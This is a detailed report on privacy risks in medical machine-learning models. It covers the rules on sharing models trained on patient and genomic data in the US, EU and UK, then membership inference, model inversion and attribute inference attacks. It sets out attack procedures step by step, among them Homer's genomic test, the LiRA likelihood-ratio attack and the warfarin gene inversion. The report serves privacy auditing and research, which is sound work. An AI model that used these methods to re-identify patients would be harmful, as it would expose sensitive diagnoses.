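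The NIH rule also makes research harder to check. *Transformer models in genomics* argues that independent groups need access to weights, code and training data to audit a model or reproduce its results, and treats open release as a condition of clinical use. Under the NIH rule, another group can get approval to examine the model while the project is running, but the original researchers have to delete it afterward. Anyone who later doubts the results must train a new model, which may be expensive and may not behave the same way.

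*Regulating genome language models* considers a hypothetical consortium that wants to publish a model trained on genomic data. The paper accepts that outsiders might probe the weights to identify participants, and proposes certifying models before release alongside technical protections. This would answer the main objection to the NIH rule, but only if regulators could agree on which tests a model must pass. Until they do, a pause is defensible, though it becomes harder to defend the longer NIH goes without saying what evidence would end it.

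### Limits on sending bulk health data abroad

A US hospital can also face restrictions unrelated to patient consent. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025, 28 CFR part 202, limits transactions that would give certain countries access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule also covers companies and people with specified ties to them.

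The limits apply to genomic data on more than 100 people and to personal health data on more than 10,000. Hospital A's 10,000 records would be just below the second threshold, but pooling them with hospital B's 1,000 would exceed it. The rule covers even anonymised and encrypted data. It prohibits selling or licensing bulk health data to the listed countries, and allows some other dealings, such as employing staff or hiring suppliers, only with extra security.

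In one of the rule's own examples, a US company trains a chatbot on Americans' health data and sells access to customers worldwide, including its parent company in a country of concern. The chatbot can reproduce the training data in reply to certain queries. If the company knew or should have known this, selling that access is a prohibited transaction, even though the licence does not offer the data themselves. Withholding the weights would not be a defence, because the customers in the example can only query the chatbot. The four-weight readmission model is very different, because no query could make it reproduce a patient's record.

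The rule exempts work under federal research grants, but since April 2025 NIH has separately barred institutions in countries of concern from its controlled-access data. The repository standards in NIH (2025) build on that ban. Supporters of tighter controls see genomic data as a strategic asset. In its *NIH Public Comment* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, urges NIH to protect its repositories from Chinese efforts to steal and exploit the data. This concern applies to a published weights file only if the file reveals individual data or gives away a valuable capability. Privacy tests can check for the first risk but not the second.

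### What may leave a secure processing environment in Europe

The European Health Data Space Regulation, which entered into force in March 2025, will give researchers and companies a common route to health data across the EU. They will apply to a *health data access body*, a public authority that can issue permits for purposes that include research and training and testing AI. Permit holders will work on the data in a *secure processing environment*, the EU's term for a trusted research environment.

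The main rules on this use of data apply from 26 March 2029. Genomic data and some other types follow on 26 March 2031.

Users may download only non-personal data from the environment, and the access body must review what they ask to take out. They must publish their results within 18 months of finishing the work, and those results may contain only anonymous data. The Regulation has no separate test for a model's weights, so an access body will have to decide whether a weights file is personal data. The EDPB's opinion on anonymous models is the obvious place to start.

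This should be easy for the four-weight readmission model, but the developer of a model with millions of weights could spend a year training it and then find that it cannot leave the research facility. A hospital would have little use for a model that cannot receive its new patients' details. Before they start training, developers should therefore find out what evidence the access body will want.

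Federated learning between secure environments would raise the question of whether an update may leave in every round, because each update has to leave the environment where the site computed it. Staff could not realistically review 100 updates by hand, so the access bodies would need to either approve an automatic review procedure in advance or treat the connected environments as a single protected system.

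When a permit expires, the environment has six months to delete the data. The deletion does not affect an anonymous model the user has already taken out. If an attack later showed that the model was not anonymous, deleting the original records would not solve the problem.

### How research environments check a model

Staff at the UK's many trusted research environments are used to checking tables and charts before release. If a table shows that only one patient in a town had a rare disease, they can remove that row or combine it with another. They cannot check a model file of several million weights by reading it.

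GRAIMATTER, a UK project, published recommendations in 2022 on how these environments could handle models. It advises researchers to say early on that they want to take a model out, so that staff can discuss which types of model are suitable, and to keep some patients' records out of training. Staff can later compare how the model behaves on these *held-out patients* and on the patients it was trained on. If a model still carries too much risk, the environment can refuse to release it or consider a more limited form of access.

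SACRO-ML, a free software package that grew out of this work, carries out many of the checks. It includes versions of common training methods that warn researchers about risky settings. It also runs simulated attacks on the finished model, including membership inference, and produces a report for the staff who decide on release.

Some of its tests check the model's structure without attacking it. A *decision tree*, for example, sorts patients into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions and gives everyone in a group the same risk. Suppose only one of A's patients is over 100 with raised creatinine and a recent hospital stay, and the tree puts this patient in a group alone. A predicted risk of 100% for that group would reveal that the patient returned to hospital. Staff can require a minimum group size, such as 10 patients, and ask the researcher to retrain the tree.

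Another structural test uses the ratio of training records to weights, which the EDPB also mentions. The readmission model passes easily. Delphi-2M would fail, but so would almost any large neural network, whether or not it had memorised anyone's records. The simulated attacks are therefore more informative for these models.

RELEASE-AI, another UK initiative, deals with releasing models from trusted research environments. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) sets out how the government expects organisations to give approved users access to genomic data.

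LeakPro, the Swedish tool developed after the readmission case at IMY, can test the updates in federated learning and *synthetic data* (artificial records designed to resemble real ones), as well as finished models. The two Swedish care providers could use it to measure a risk that IMY had only been able to describe. The hospitals and their regulator still have to decide how much leakage is acceptable.

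Testing each model in this way is fairer to researchers than banning a whole class of models, but it takes skilled staff and computing time. A test for membership inference may require training many similar models for comparison. An environment without those resources may have to refuse all large models, which would leave its researchers in much the same position as those under the NIH rule.

### What a hospital can withdraw later

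If patients withdraw their consent, a contract ends, or someone discovers a new attack, how much a hospital can do depends on whether it shared a trained model, used federated learning or pooled its records.

| Arrangement | What the hospital can still stop | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | Further use of its records, if the central store deletes them | Models already trained on the records and any copies that users downloaded |
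| Trusted research environment | All access to the records | Models and results that staff have already released |
| Weights file | The supply of new versions | Every copy of the file and any model that recipients built from it |
| Query service | All further queries | Past predictions and any copy of the model that users built from them |
| Federated learning | Further updates from its own site | The effect of its earlier updates on the shared weights, which every participant may hold |

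A query service gives the hospital the most control over a trained model, because the hospital can switch it off the same day. If the hospital has shared a weights file instead, it relies on recipients to delete it. A contract can require deletion and written confirmation, but the hospital cannot check every laptop and backup. If hospital B has trained A's model further on its own patients, the contract also needs to specify whether B must delete the new version.

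A hospital that leaves federated learning early cannot simply subtract its contribution, because every later update from the other sites started from weights that its patients' data had already influenced. An ensemble is much easier to change, because the user can drop one hospital's model and keep the rest.

*Machine unlearning* is a group of methods for removing the influence of particular records from a trained model. The surest method is to retrain the model without those records, but this takes a lot of computation for a large model. One method that takes less computation divides the records into groups from the start and trains a separate model on each. If hospital A divided its 10,000 patients into ten groups, it would need to retrain only one of the ten models to remove a patient. Other methods adjust the existing weights to approximate the result of retraining, but it is hard to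 prove that they have removed all of the records' influence. None of these methods changes copies that other people already hold. Someone with both the old and new versions might compare them to learn about the removed patient.

### A researcher who wants to publish the weights

Suppose a researcher at a US university has NIH approval to use controlled-access data on the genomes and medical histories of people with heart failure. The researcher trains a generative model on these data, and a journal asks for the weights so that readers can check the results.

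Under the March 2025 notice, the researcher cannot post the model file. The notice has no exception for models that resist attack in tests, and it applies even though the training data identify participants only by code. The researcher can give the model to a colleague at another university if NIH approves that colleague for the same project.

If the researcher offers readers a query service instead, there are three reasons to get written permission before opening it to the public. NIH restricts sharing the model as well as its weights. It already counts imputed genetic data as derivatives, so some of the model's outputs might be derivatives too. It is also cautious about imputation servers.

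The researcher can publish the training code, a description of the model and its measured accuracy, as long as none of these contains controlled data. Other approved users could then retrain the model. The journal could choose reviewers who are approved users, though finding them may take time.

When the project ends, the researcher must delete the model or apply for renewal. NIH allows institutions to keep an encrypted copy of the minimum data needed to support published results, but the notice specifically prohibits them from keeping a generative model.

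If readers mainly need a way to estimate risk, the researcher could fit a logistic regression to the same data. The March 2025 notice does not cover that kind of model, and its coefficients look much more like an ordinary research finding. The researcher should still ask NIH to confirm this in writing, because the general definition of a derivative is broad. The researcher could also train the generative model again on data whose participants agreed to open sharing. That model might be less accurate, but the NIH notice would not prevent the researcher from publishing it.

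In a UK trusted research environment, the same researcher could submit the generative model for testing and might be allowed to take it out. Under the European rules for genomic data that apply from 2031, the researcher would have to convince the access body that the weights were not personal data. In all three places, the researcher should settle whether the model can be published before training it, because a model that cannot be published may not be worth building.

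## Detecting whether a patient was in the training data

In *membership inference*, an attacker who already has some or all of a person's record learns from the model only that the record was in its training data. That fact can be harmless or very sensitive, depending on what the training patients have in common.

Membership in a model's training data reveals a diagnosis if an HIV clinic trained the model on its own patients, but little more than that the person was once a patient if a general hospital trained it on everybody it admitted over ten years. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Somebody who has only a person's blood results could use the model to find out that the person has cancer. In the Swedish readmission case, membership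 in hospital A's training data would likewise reveal heart failure.

### The genomic precedent

Geneticists met this problem before machine-learning researchers did. Studies of the genetics of disease used to publish how common each variant was among the participants, for hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* that an individual could be picked out from these figures, contrary to the usual assumption that averages over many people prevented this.

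Their method needs the person's own genetic data, the study's averages and the averages for a reference population of similar ancestry. For each position, it calculates

D = |person − reference| − |person − study|

The person's value is 0, 0.5 or 1, for zero, one or two copies of the variant. If the variant makes up 30% of copies at its position in the genome in the reference population and 31% in the study, and the person has two copies, then D = 0.70 − 0.69 = 0.01. This person is therefore very slightly closer to the study than to the reference population.

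A difference that small at one position can't show whether someone took part, but a participant pulls the study's averages towards their own genes at every position, and the small shifts add up. The test divides the average D by its standard error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of positions. With 500,000 independent positions, an average D equal to 0.3% of its standard deviation across positions would be about two standard errors above zero.

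Homer and colleagues tested the method on laboratory mixtures of DNA, some from more than 200 people, and detected individuals who had each contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA. NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, responded by restricting access to such averages, according to *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*. NIH has since relaxed its rules on summary results.

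The attack works because a genetic study publishes many averages about few people. A study with 1,000 participants and 500,000 positions publishes 500 averages per participant. The four-weight readmission model has one weight for every 2,500 patients, but a large neural network's ratio of weights to patients can be much closer to the genetic study's ratio of averages to participants.

### How the attack works on a model

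Training reduces a model's loss on its training records, so the model usually predicts those patients' outcomes slightly better than those of similar patients who were not in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, were the first to use this difference to attack machine-learning models. They could only query the target model, and they trained a second model to recognise how the target responds to its training records. Their targets included models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, and one of their datasets came from hospital discharge records.

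The simplest version of the attack flags every patient whose outcome the model predicts well. It doesn't work well, because some patients are easy to predict. A 70-year-old with healthy kidneys and no recent hospital stay will probably not be readmitted, and A's model will predict this whether or not the patient was in its training data. The attacker needs to know whether the prediction is better than it would have been if the model had been trained without that patient's record.

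Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, estimate this with a *likelihood-ratio attack*, known as LiRA:

1. The attacker collects records similar to the training data and trains many comparison models, half of them with the target patient's record and half without it.
2. The attacker asks each comparison model for the probability of what actually happened to the patient, and converts it to z = ln(p / (1 − p)).
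3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the z values from the models trained with the record and another to those from the models trained without it.
4. The attacker queries the real model about the patient and calculates how much better its z fits the first curve than the second.

In an invented example, a large model is tested for an unusual patient, a 44-year-old who did return to hospital. Comparison models trained without this patient give an average z of −0.5, which is a 38% chance of returning. Those trained with the patient average 1.0, or 73%. The standard deviation is 0.5 in both groups. If the real model gives a z of 1.1, that value is about 160 times more likely under the curve for models trained with the patient than under the curve for models trained without, which is strong evidence that the patient was in the training data.

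For most patients the two curves almost coincide. In A's four-weight model, adding one typical patient who returned would raise that patient's own z by roughly 0.002, while training on a different 10,000 patients would typically change it by about 0.05. The attack would therefore be little better than guessing. Patients who differ from everyone else are easier to detect, because a flexible model can fit their outcomes only by adjusting to them individually.

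Carlini and colleagues trained up to 256 comparison models for each attack, but newer versions of the attack need far fewer. Knolle and colleagues used a version that works with one or two comparison models.

#### Query-only and weight access

The attack needs only a model's predictions, so it works on a query service as well as on a weights file. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) cite earlier research finding that access to the weights sometimes helps, but only marginally, because a model's loss on a record is already the best single sign of membership.

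Keeping the model on its own server therefore gives Hospital A little protection against membership inference. Limiting the number of queries won't protect a particular patient either, since an attacker may need only one query about that person, and it looks like any other query. Hospital A could return only a label such as "high risk", without a probability, which gives the attacker less information. Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks that use only labels can identify patients in the training data with few false alarms.

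### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers used to judge these attacks by their accuracy on an equal mix of *members*, whose records were in the training data, and non-members, so random guessing would score 50%. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, even though the first seriously breaches a few people's privacy and the second is useless.

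An attack can also be less accurate when it is most confident than it is overall. In one test on an image classifier, flagging images with a low loss as training data was 60% accurate overall, but only 48% accurate for the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where the attack was most confident. The attack was good at recognising images that the model had not trained on.

They recommend measuring the share of members an attack catches (the *true-positive rate*) when it wrongly flags very few non-members (a low *false-positive rate*). On a similar classifier, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood-ratio attack caught 8.4% of members and the low-loss attack caught none. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) argues that this measure also suits the GDPR's "reasonably likely" test.

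#### A worked base rate

Even an attack with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if few of the people tested were in the training data. Suppose an attacker has records of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data. The table compares two attacks.

| Attack | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 10% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate | 100 | 990 | 9% |
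| Catches 2% of members at a 0.01% false-alarm rate | 20 | about 10 | 67% |

The second attack finds a fifth as many members, but its flags are much more believable. The last column is the attack's *precision*:

precision = (π × true-positive rate) / (π × true-positive rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

Here π is the share of candidates who were in the training data, 1% in this example. It depends on what the attacker already knows. If hospital B tests only heart-failure patients who live near A, perhaps half of them were treated there, and the first attack's precision would then be 91%. A neighbouring hospital can therefore learn more from the same model than a stranger can. (The stranger does learn something, since a flag raises the chance that a person was in the data from 1% to 9%.)

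#### The attack under realistic conditions

Jebreel and Sánchez think earlier tests made the likelihood-ratio attack look too strong. Many of the target models were far more confident on their training data than on new data. The testers also used the target model's scores for known members to set the cut-off for flagging a record, which a real attacker could not do.

They repeated the attack on models trained with ordinary methods for preventing *overfitting*, which is when a model fits its training records too closely to work as well on new ones. On a standard collection of small photographs, the share of members correctly identified at a 0.1% false-alarm rate fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. It fell to 0.5% when the model had first learned from a large public image collection. Both changes also made the model slightly more accurate on new images.

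The attacker's cut-off was unreliable too. Jebreel and Sánchez used the comparison models to set it for a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, but the rate averaged 0.033% on the better-trained photograph models. If 1% of candidates were members, precision averaged 67% and varied widely between target models.

A hospital can get a first indication of the risk without running an attack by dividing the model's average loss on held-out patients by its average loss on training patients. This ratio was 71 for the original photograph model, even though the model correctly classified 93.6% of new images, compared with 99.9% of training images. With the better methods, the ratio was below 2 and the attack was much weaker. But the ratio is an average, so a few patients could be badly exposed even when it is low. The experiments also used photographs, traffic signs and shopping records, not medical data.

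### Results on medical models

Knolle and colleagues measured the risk for each patient. They used seven medical datasets, which included scans and other images, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and health records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random subsets of about half the patients, taking precautions against overfitting. For each record, they compared the models trained on it with those trained without it and calculated an AUC, which is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it. Each patient's score was the highest AUC among their records, because an attacker needs to recognise only one.

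In every dataset, a small number of patients had scores near 1, meaning that an attacker with the right comparison models could nearly always tell whether a model had been trained on their data. A hospital would have missed this risk if it had looked only at the average over all records, where the attack did little better than guessing.

Larger models exposed more patients. On a collection of photographs of skin conditions, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest network, but about 1 in 10 did with a much larger model. The larger model was also considerably better at diagnosis, so the hospital would have to weigh better diagnosis against privacy. The larger model had first been trained on more than 14 million everyday images, which suggests that pretraining of the kind that helped Jebreel and Sánchez's models doesn't always offset the risk from a model's size.

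An attack with a "near-perfect" score can still make errors. If the scores with and without a record in the training data have the same spread, an AUC of 0.95 lets the attacker detect half of the people in the data while wrongly flagging 1% of those who are not. A flag would then be correct about 34% of the time for a person with a 1% prior chance of being in the data, and 98% of the time for a person with a 50% prior chance.

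#### What the attacker has to know

An attacker rarely has a patient's complete record. Knolle and colleagues found that using partial records usually weakened the attack, but some patients were still easy to detect from their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs, or from one of the twelve signals in an ECG. A relative or employer might know some of those facts.

For text, the attacker may know the facts but not the exact words. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack that rewords questions and answers without changing the medical facts, to test whether the model's output still reveals membership in the training data.

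Knolle and colleagues also attacked two freely available models that read chest X-rays. They used a third public model for comparison and trained no models themselves, so the attack could run on an ordinary computer. The AUC over all records was 0.61 for one model and 0.65 for the other. However, the members and non-members came from two different X-ray collections, so part of the result may come from differences between the collections. Knolle and colleagues point out that a real attacker might face the same differences, but the result is still weaker evidence of memorisation than their main experiment.

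#### A model trained on health records

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues ran several tests, including membership inference, on a model that predicts the next entry in a patient's record. They had trained it on MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of hospital records, so they knew which patients were in the training data. They gave the model 10,000 samples from training and test patients, each containing 1,024 *tokens* (the codes that make up a record). For each sample, they averaged the log probabilities of the tokens the model rated least likely. The average was slightly higher for training patients, but the difference was not statistically significant.

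This result is reassuring about the average patient, especially because the attacker had so much of each record. It is much weaker evidence about unusual patients, because the test measured a difference between two whole groups and had no comparison models to show how predictable each patient would have been if they had not been in the training data. Knolle and colleagues' models would also have looked fairly safe in such a test. Tonekaboni and colleagues themselves call for tests on individuals.

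#### The most exposed patients

Some groups are overrepresented among the patients who are easiest to detect. Knolle and colleagues examined the most exposed 1% of records in an emergency department dataset. Records from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were 126% more common in this 1% than in the whole dataset. Records from Black patients were 31% more common, and those from patients with cancer 18% more common.

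These figures are relative, meaning that about 2.3% of the Medicaid patients' records were among the most exposed 1% of all records. Most records from every demographic group were outside that 1%, so a hospital can't identify its exposed patients by their demographic group.

Tonekaboni and colleagues single out two groups: patients with a diagnosis that appears only once in the training data, and patients over 85, who make up about 5% of the MIMIC records. A model is more likely to overfit to these patients, and they are easier to identify if it does.

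A hospital can't reliably identify which of its patients need protection by running one round of attacks. When Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the whole process with different random settings, the attack flagged quite different records at very low false-alarm rates. Ranking records by their likelihood ratios gave more stable results, but even the top of that ranking varied. Knolle and colleagues got precise estimates by training 200 models, which may take more computing power than a hospital has if its model is large.

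### Does federated training lower the risk?

In *A federated learning-based privacy-preserving image processing framework for brain tumor detection*, Al-Saleh, Tejani and colleagues (2025) report a simulation in which a membership attack was 87% accurate against a centrally trained model and 54% accurate against a federated one. They conclude that federated learning considerably reduces what an attacker can infer about patients.

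The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. Al-Saleh and colleagues report the two accuracies but not the false-alarm rates or what the attacker could see. Accuracy also depends on the mix of members and non-members. Their other experiments used 2,400 training images and 200 test images at a time. If the attack used the same split, answering "member" every time would be 92% accurate. The training images included artificial MRI scans and the test images did not, so an attack could also have scored well by telling artificial scans from real ones.

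The federated system reportedly also used differential privacy and secure aggregation, so federated training may not have caused the drop. A fair test would train both models on the same patients, to a similar loss and with the same protections. It would then run the same attack on both finished models and report how many patients in the training data the attack correctly identified at a low false-alarm rate.

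In theory, such a test should show little difference between federated and pooled training. With one full training step per round, federated averaging matches pooled training, so any attack on the finished model must work equally well on both. With more local steps per round, the weights differ, and the risk could be higher or lower than with pooled training. Knolle and colleagues say federated learning gives no protection against their attack, which targets the finished model.

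Joining a federation may still make hospital B's patients harder to detect, because a model trained on 11,000 patients usually depends less on each of them than a model of the same size trained only on B's 1,000. But pooling the records would have the same benefit.

#### What the other participants can see

In federated learning, an attacker may also have access to the updates or successive versions of the shared model. *United We Defend* (2026) describes several attacks that use this information. Some compare a hospital's update with the gradient that the target patient's record would produce. Others track the model's loss on that record over many rounds and tend to be more effective. One of them, FedMIA, adapts the likelihood-ratio attack to signals collected during training.

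Hospital B's update is likely to reveal more than the final model because the server has not yet averaged it with A's. After many local training steps, the update resembles a model trained only on B's 1,000 patients. *Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, a survey, warns that small and unusual local datasets increase overfitting, which raises the risk of membership inference. An attack on a single hospital's update also shows where the patient was treated, which an attack on the shared model may not.

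*Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* uses FedMIA to attack a system that turns MRI scans into artificial CT scans. The attacker reads each centre's gradients and tries to work out whether a given pair of scans was in any centre's training data. Model transfer avoids this particular exposure because hospital A never sends out its intermediate updates.

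### Can an attack prove that a record was used?

A patient who suspects that a company trained a model on their record without permission might want to use membership inference as evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this would not be sound. The patient would have to show that the model would be unlikely to behave as it does if it had not been trained on the record. That requires knowing how often the same training process, without the record, would produce an equally suspicious result. An outsider would struggle to estimate this because they don't know what else was in the training data and usually can't retrain the model.

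Testing the attack on other people's records doesn't show how often it would give a false alarm for a particular patient. Suppose half of all models trained without this patient's record would still predict the patient's outcome suspiciously well, but none would do so for anyone else. A test on other patients would find no false alarms, although the false-alarm rate for this patient is 50%. Patients admitted after the model's release are certainly not in its training data, but treatments and record-keeping may have changed by then, which might make the model's predictions for them less accurate.

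The attack can also mistake one patient for another. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) shows that attacks often flag records that closely resemble a real member. Rezaei and Liu conclude that an attack can identify a small group of similar records that a model has memorised, but can't reliably identify which of them it was trained on. A company accused of using one patient's record could reply that it had used a similar patient's.

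Zhang and colleagues accept some other kinds of evidence. One is a *canary*, an invented record that the owner of a dataset plants before sharing it. Hospital A could write 1,000 equally plausible invented patients, choose one at random and add it to the records it sends out. A model that wasn't trained on the canary would have at most a 1% chance of ranking it among the ten it predicts best out of the 1,000, so such a ranking is evidence that the model was trained on it. This could help A enforce a data-use agreement, but it does not help a patient whose record is already in somebody's dataset. Zhang and colleagues also accept hidden statistical marks in text, and the recovery of a long passage of the original data from the model.

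Their objection doesn't apply to a hospital that tests its own model, because the hospital knows which records it used and can train comparison models without them. Even where the objection does apply, people who don't need proof can still harm patients. An insurer, for example, could turn down an applicant it wrongly believed had been treated for HIV.

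## Recovering a patient's details from a finished model

Membership inference shows only that a patient's record was in the training data. Other attacks try to recover details about the patient. In *attribute inference*, an attacker who knows part of a patient's record uses the model to work out a missing part, such as a diagnosis. An attacker may also try to make the model reproduce part of the record itself, such as a sentence from a doctor's note.

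*Memorisation* is what a model retains about a training patient beyond what it would predict for a similar patient it had never seen. A correct answer alone doesn't show memorisation, because medical models are supposed to infer one fact from others. Tonekaboni and colleagues give the example of a model that suggests tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, which it can do because it has learned that these symptoms can indicate the disease. It would be more worrying if the model suggested tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain, merely because that patient's training record mentions it.

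In real cases, it is harder to tell whether a prediction comes from a memorised record or a general medical pattern. In one test by Tonekaboni and colleagues, a model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. This reflects a general pattern, since doctors often order this count for people with HIV. In another test, the model predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record showed little more than a history of falls and a short emergency visit. The researchers flagged this as suspicious, but drinking is a common cause of falls, so this prediction may also reflect a general pattern. A prediction of HIV from the same record would be much harder to explain that way. Researchers can avoid judging each case by eye if they run the same test on patients left out of the training data, whom the model cannot have memorised.

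### Inferring a gene from a dose of warfarin

The drug warfarin prevents blood clots. Too little can leave a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause dangerous bleeding. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, so researchers have built models that predict it from a patient's genes, age, height, weight and other facts. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) ran one of these models backwards to infer a patient's genes from the dose, an attack they called *model inversion*.

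The model was a linear regression trained on 2,644 patients. The attacker knows the patient's background and actual dose, and proceeds as follows:

1. Enter the known details into the model with each possible version of the gene in turn.
2. Compare each predicted dose with the patient's actual dose, allowing for the model's usual error.
3. Multiply this measure of fit by how common the version is among patients in general.
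4. Choose the version with the highest result.

VKORC1 comes in three versions. In an invented example, a patient takes 3 mg a day and the model's typical error is 1 mg:

| Version | Share of all patients | Predicted dose | Fit to actual dose | Probability after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 36% | 5 mg | 0.14 | 9% |
| A/G | 34% | 4 mg | 0.61 | 37% |
| A/A | 30% | 3 mg | 1.00 | 54% |

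In the real data, the attack guessed a patient's version of VKORC1 correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common version. Its best accuracy was only about 5 percentage points below that of a model built specifically to predict the gene. For CYP2C9, the attack did no better than always guessing the most common version.

Fredrikson and colleagues also tried the attack on 853 patients who were not in the training data. Their guesses about VKORC1 were only about 3 points less accurate for these patients. Roughly 19 of the 22 points gained by the attack therefore came from the link between the gene and the dose, which holds for anyone who takes warfarin. The other 3 points are evidence of memorisation. Training patients were still easier to attack on average when the researchers repeated the test with 100 other splits of the data.

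Inversion can recover much more from a face-recognition model. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that reconstructed recognisable faces by querying such a model repeatedly. These models typically have a separate output for each person, so the input that best fits an output looks like that person. The inversion attack described to IMY was much less convincing because a readmission model has one output for all its patients.

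### Inferences that work on anyone

In the warfarin study, an attacker with the model would have guessed a patient's gene variant almost as well even if that patient had refused to take part. For this reason, many researchers regard this kind of inference as science and not as a breach of privacy.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested how much having the model helps an attacker. They compared attackers who had a model with attackers who had only some similar records and used *imputation*, the standard statistical practice of filling in missing data from known patterns. Earlier attribute-inference attacks extracted nothing from the model that imputation could not supply, and they worked equally well on people outside the training data. In three of four tests, three of the attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value.

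Jayaraman and Evans then built a stronger attack that uses the weights to look for the parts of a neural network that respond most to the sensitive fact. In one experiment on Texas hospital records, the attackers had to pick out Hispanic patients. The table gives the share of correct answers among the 100 patients each attacker was most confident about.

| Similar records the attacker already has | No model | Query-only access | Weight access |
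|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An attacker with 5,000 similar records gained almost nothing from the model, but for one with only 50 records, access to the weights doubled the share of correct answers. Keeping the weights private therefore helps more against this attack than against membership inference. A stranger who downloaded the weights of hospital A's model might learn more from it than hospital B, which has 1,000 heart-failure records of its own and would learn relatively little.

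Jayaraman and Evans argue that such inferences can still harm people, whether or not their records were in the training data. That seems right, but removing a patient's record from the training data would not protect that patient, because the model would learn the same pattern from everyone else. Such an inference is also weak evidence that the weights contain personal data about A's patients, since the EDPB's test for an anonymous model concerns the people in the training data.

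### A model trained on hospital records

Tonekaboni and colleagues also tested EHRMamba2, the MIMIC-IV model they had used for membership inference, for memorisation. They gave it either a patient's age alone or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record, after removing any codes directly related to the condition in question. They had the model continue the record and measured how well the continuations predicted three groups of sensitive diagnoses. The figures are AUCs, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

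| Diagnosis | Age only | 10 codes | 20 codes | 50 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.548 | 0.672 | 0.697 | 0.742 |
| Substance abuse | 0.622 | 0.706 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| Mental health | 0.604 | 0.669 | 0.681 | 0.724 |

The rise does not by itself show memorisation, because 50 codes contain much more information about a patient than age does, and even a model that had memorised no patients would improve with them. The main results don't include matching figures for held-out patients, which would separate the two explanations. The model also made few confident predictions. With 50 codes, it produced an infectious-disease diagnosis in more than 30% of its continuations for only 23 patients. About 41% of those predictions were correct, and the model missed 98% of the patients who had such a disease.

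Their other tests found little that general medical knowledge could not explain:

- **Reconstructing the record.** The continuations closest to a patient's real record were short runs of routine laboratory tests, mostly with normal results.
- **Reading the model's internal summary of a patient.** A second model tried to predict sensitive diagnoses from the numbers with which EHRMamba2 represents a record. Its AUC stayed around 0.5.
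- **Changing the patient's age.** If a prediction disappears after a small change to a personal detail, the model may have tied it to one individual. In two examples, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed much the same at nearby ages.
- **Entering a very rare diagnosis.** Two codes that each appeared only once in the training data led to confident predictions of a sensitive condition. But one of the codes was for dependence on sedatives and the other for a mild manic episode, so each already pointed to the condition.

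The age test alone can't show whether the model memorised a patient, because age affects the risk of most diseases. These tests help find suspicious cases, but none of the cases is clearly memorisation.

### Planting random labels

In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a similar kind of model on the MIMIC-IV records of 228,508 patients. They added the missing comparison by also running every test on held-out patients.

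The researchers first gave the model up to 400 tokens of a patient's record and had it predict the next 100. More context improved the predictions for all patients, whether or not their records were in the training data. Even with the longest contexts, the model was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for the others.

The researchers next tested whether the model would reveal a diagnosis of depression. For each patient, they entered the shortest opening of the record that no other training patient shared, then generated 20 continuations. At the best stage of training, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for training patients with the diagnosis and 16.8% for held-out patients with it. It also appeared in 11% to 12% of continuations for patients without the diagnosis, so an attacker could learn very little from a single mention. The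 test could have missed some memorisation because the prompts were short and, in about a third of the patients with depression, the diagnosis first appeared after the thousandth token, possibly too late for the generated text to reach it.

The most informative test used planted labels, a version of the canaries that can help show whether someone used a dataset. Stibbe and colleagues added a random label, A or B, to the end of every patient's record and trained a second model on the labelled records. Medical knowledge can't help predict a random label, so a model that does better than chance must have memorised something about individual patients.

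They measured success by AUROC (also called AUC), which here is the probability that the model gives A a higher score for a randomly chosen patient with label A than for one with label B.

| Model | Training patients | Held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| 228,508 patients, early in training | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| 228,508 patients, best stage | 0.549 | 0.500 |
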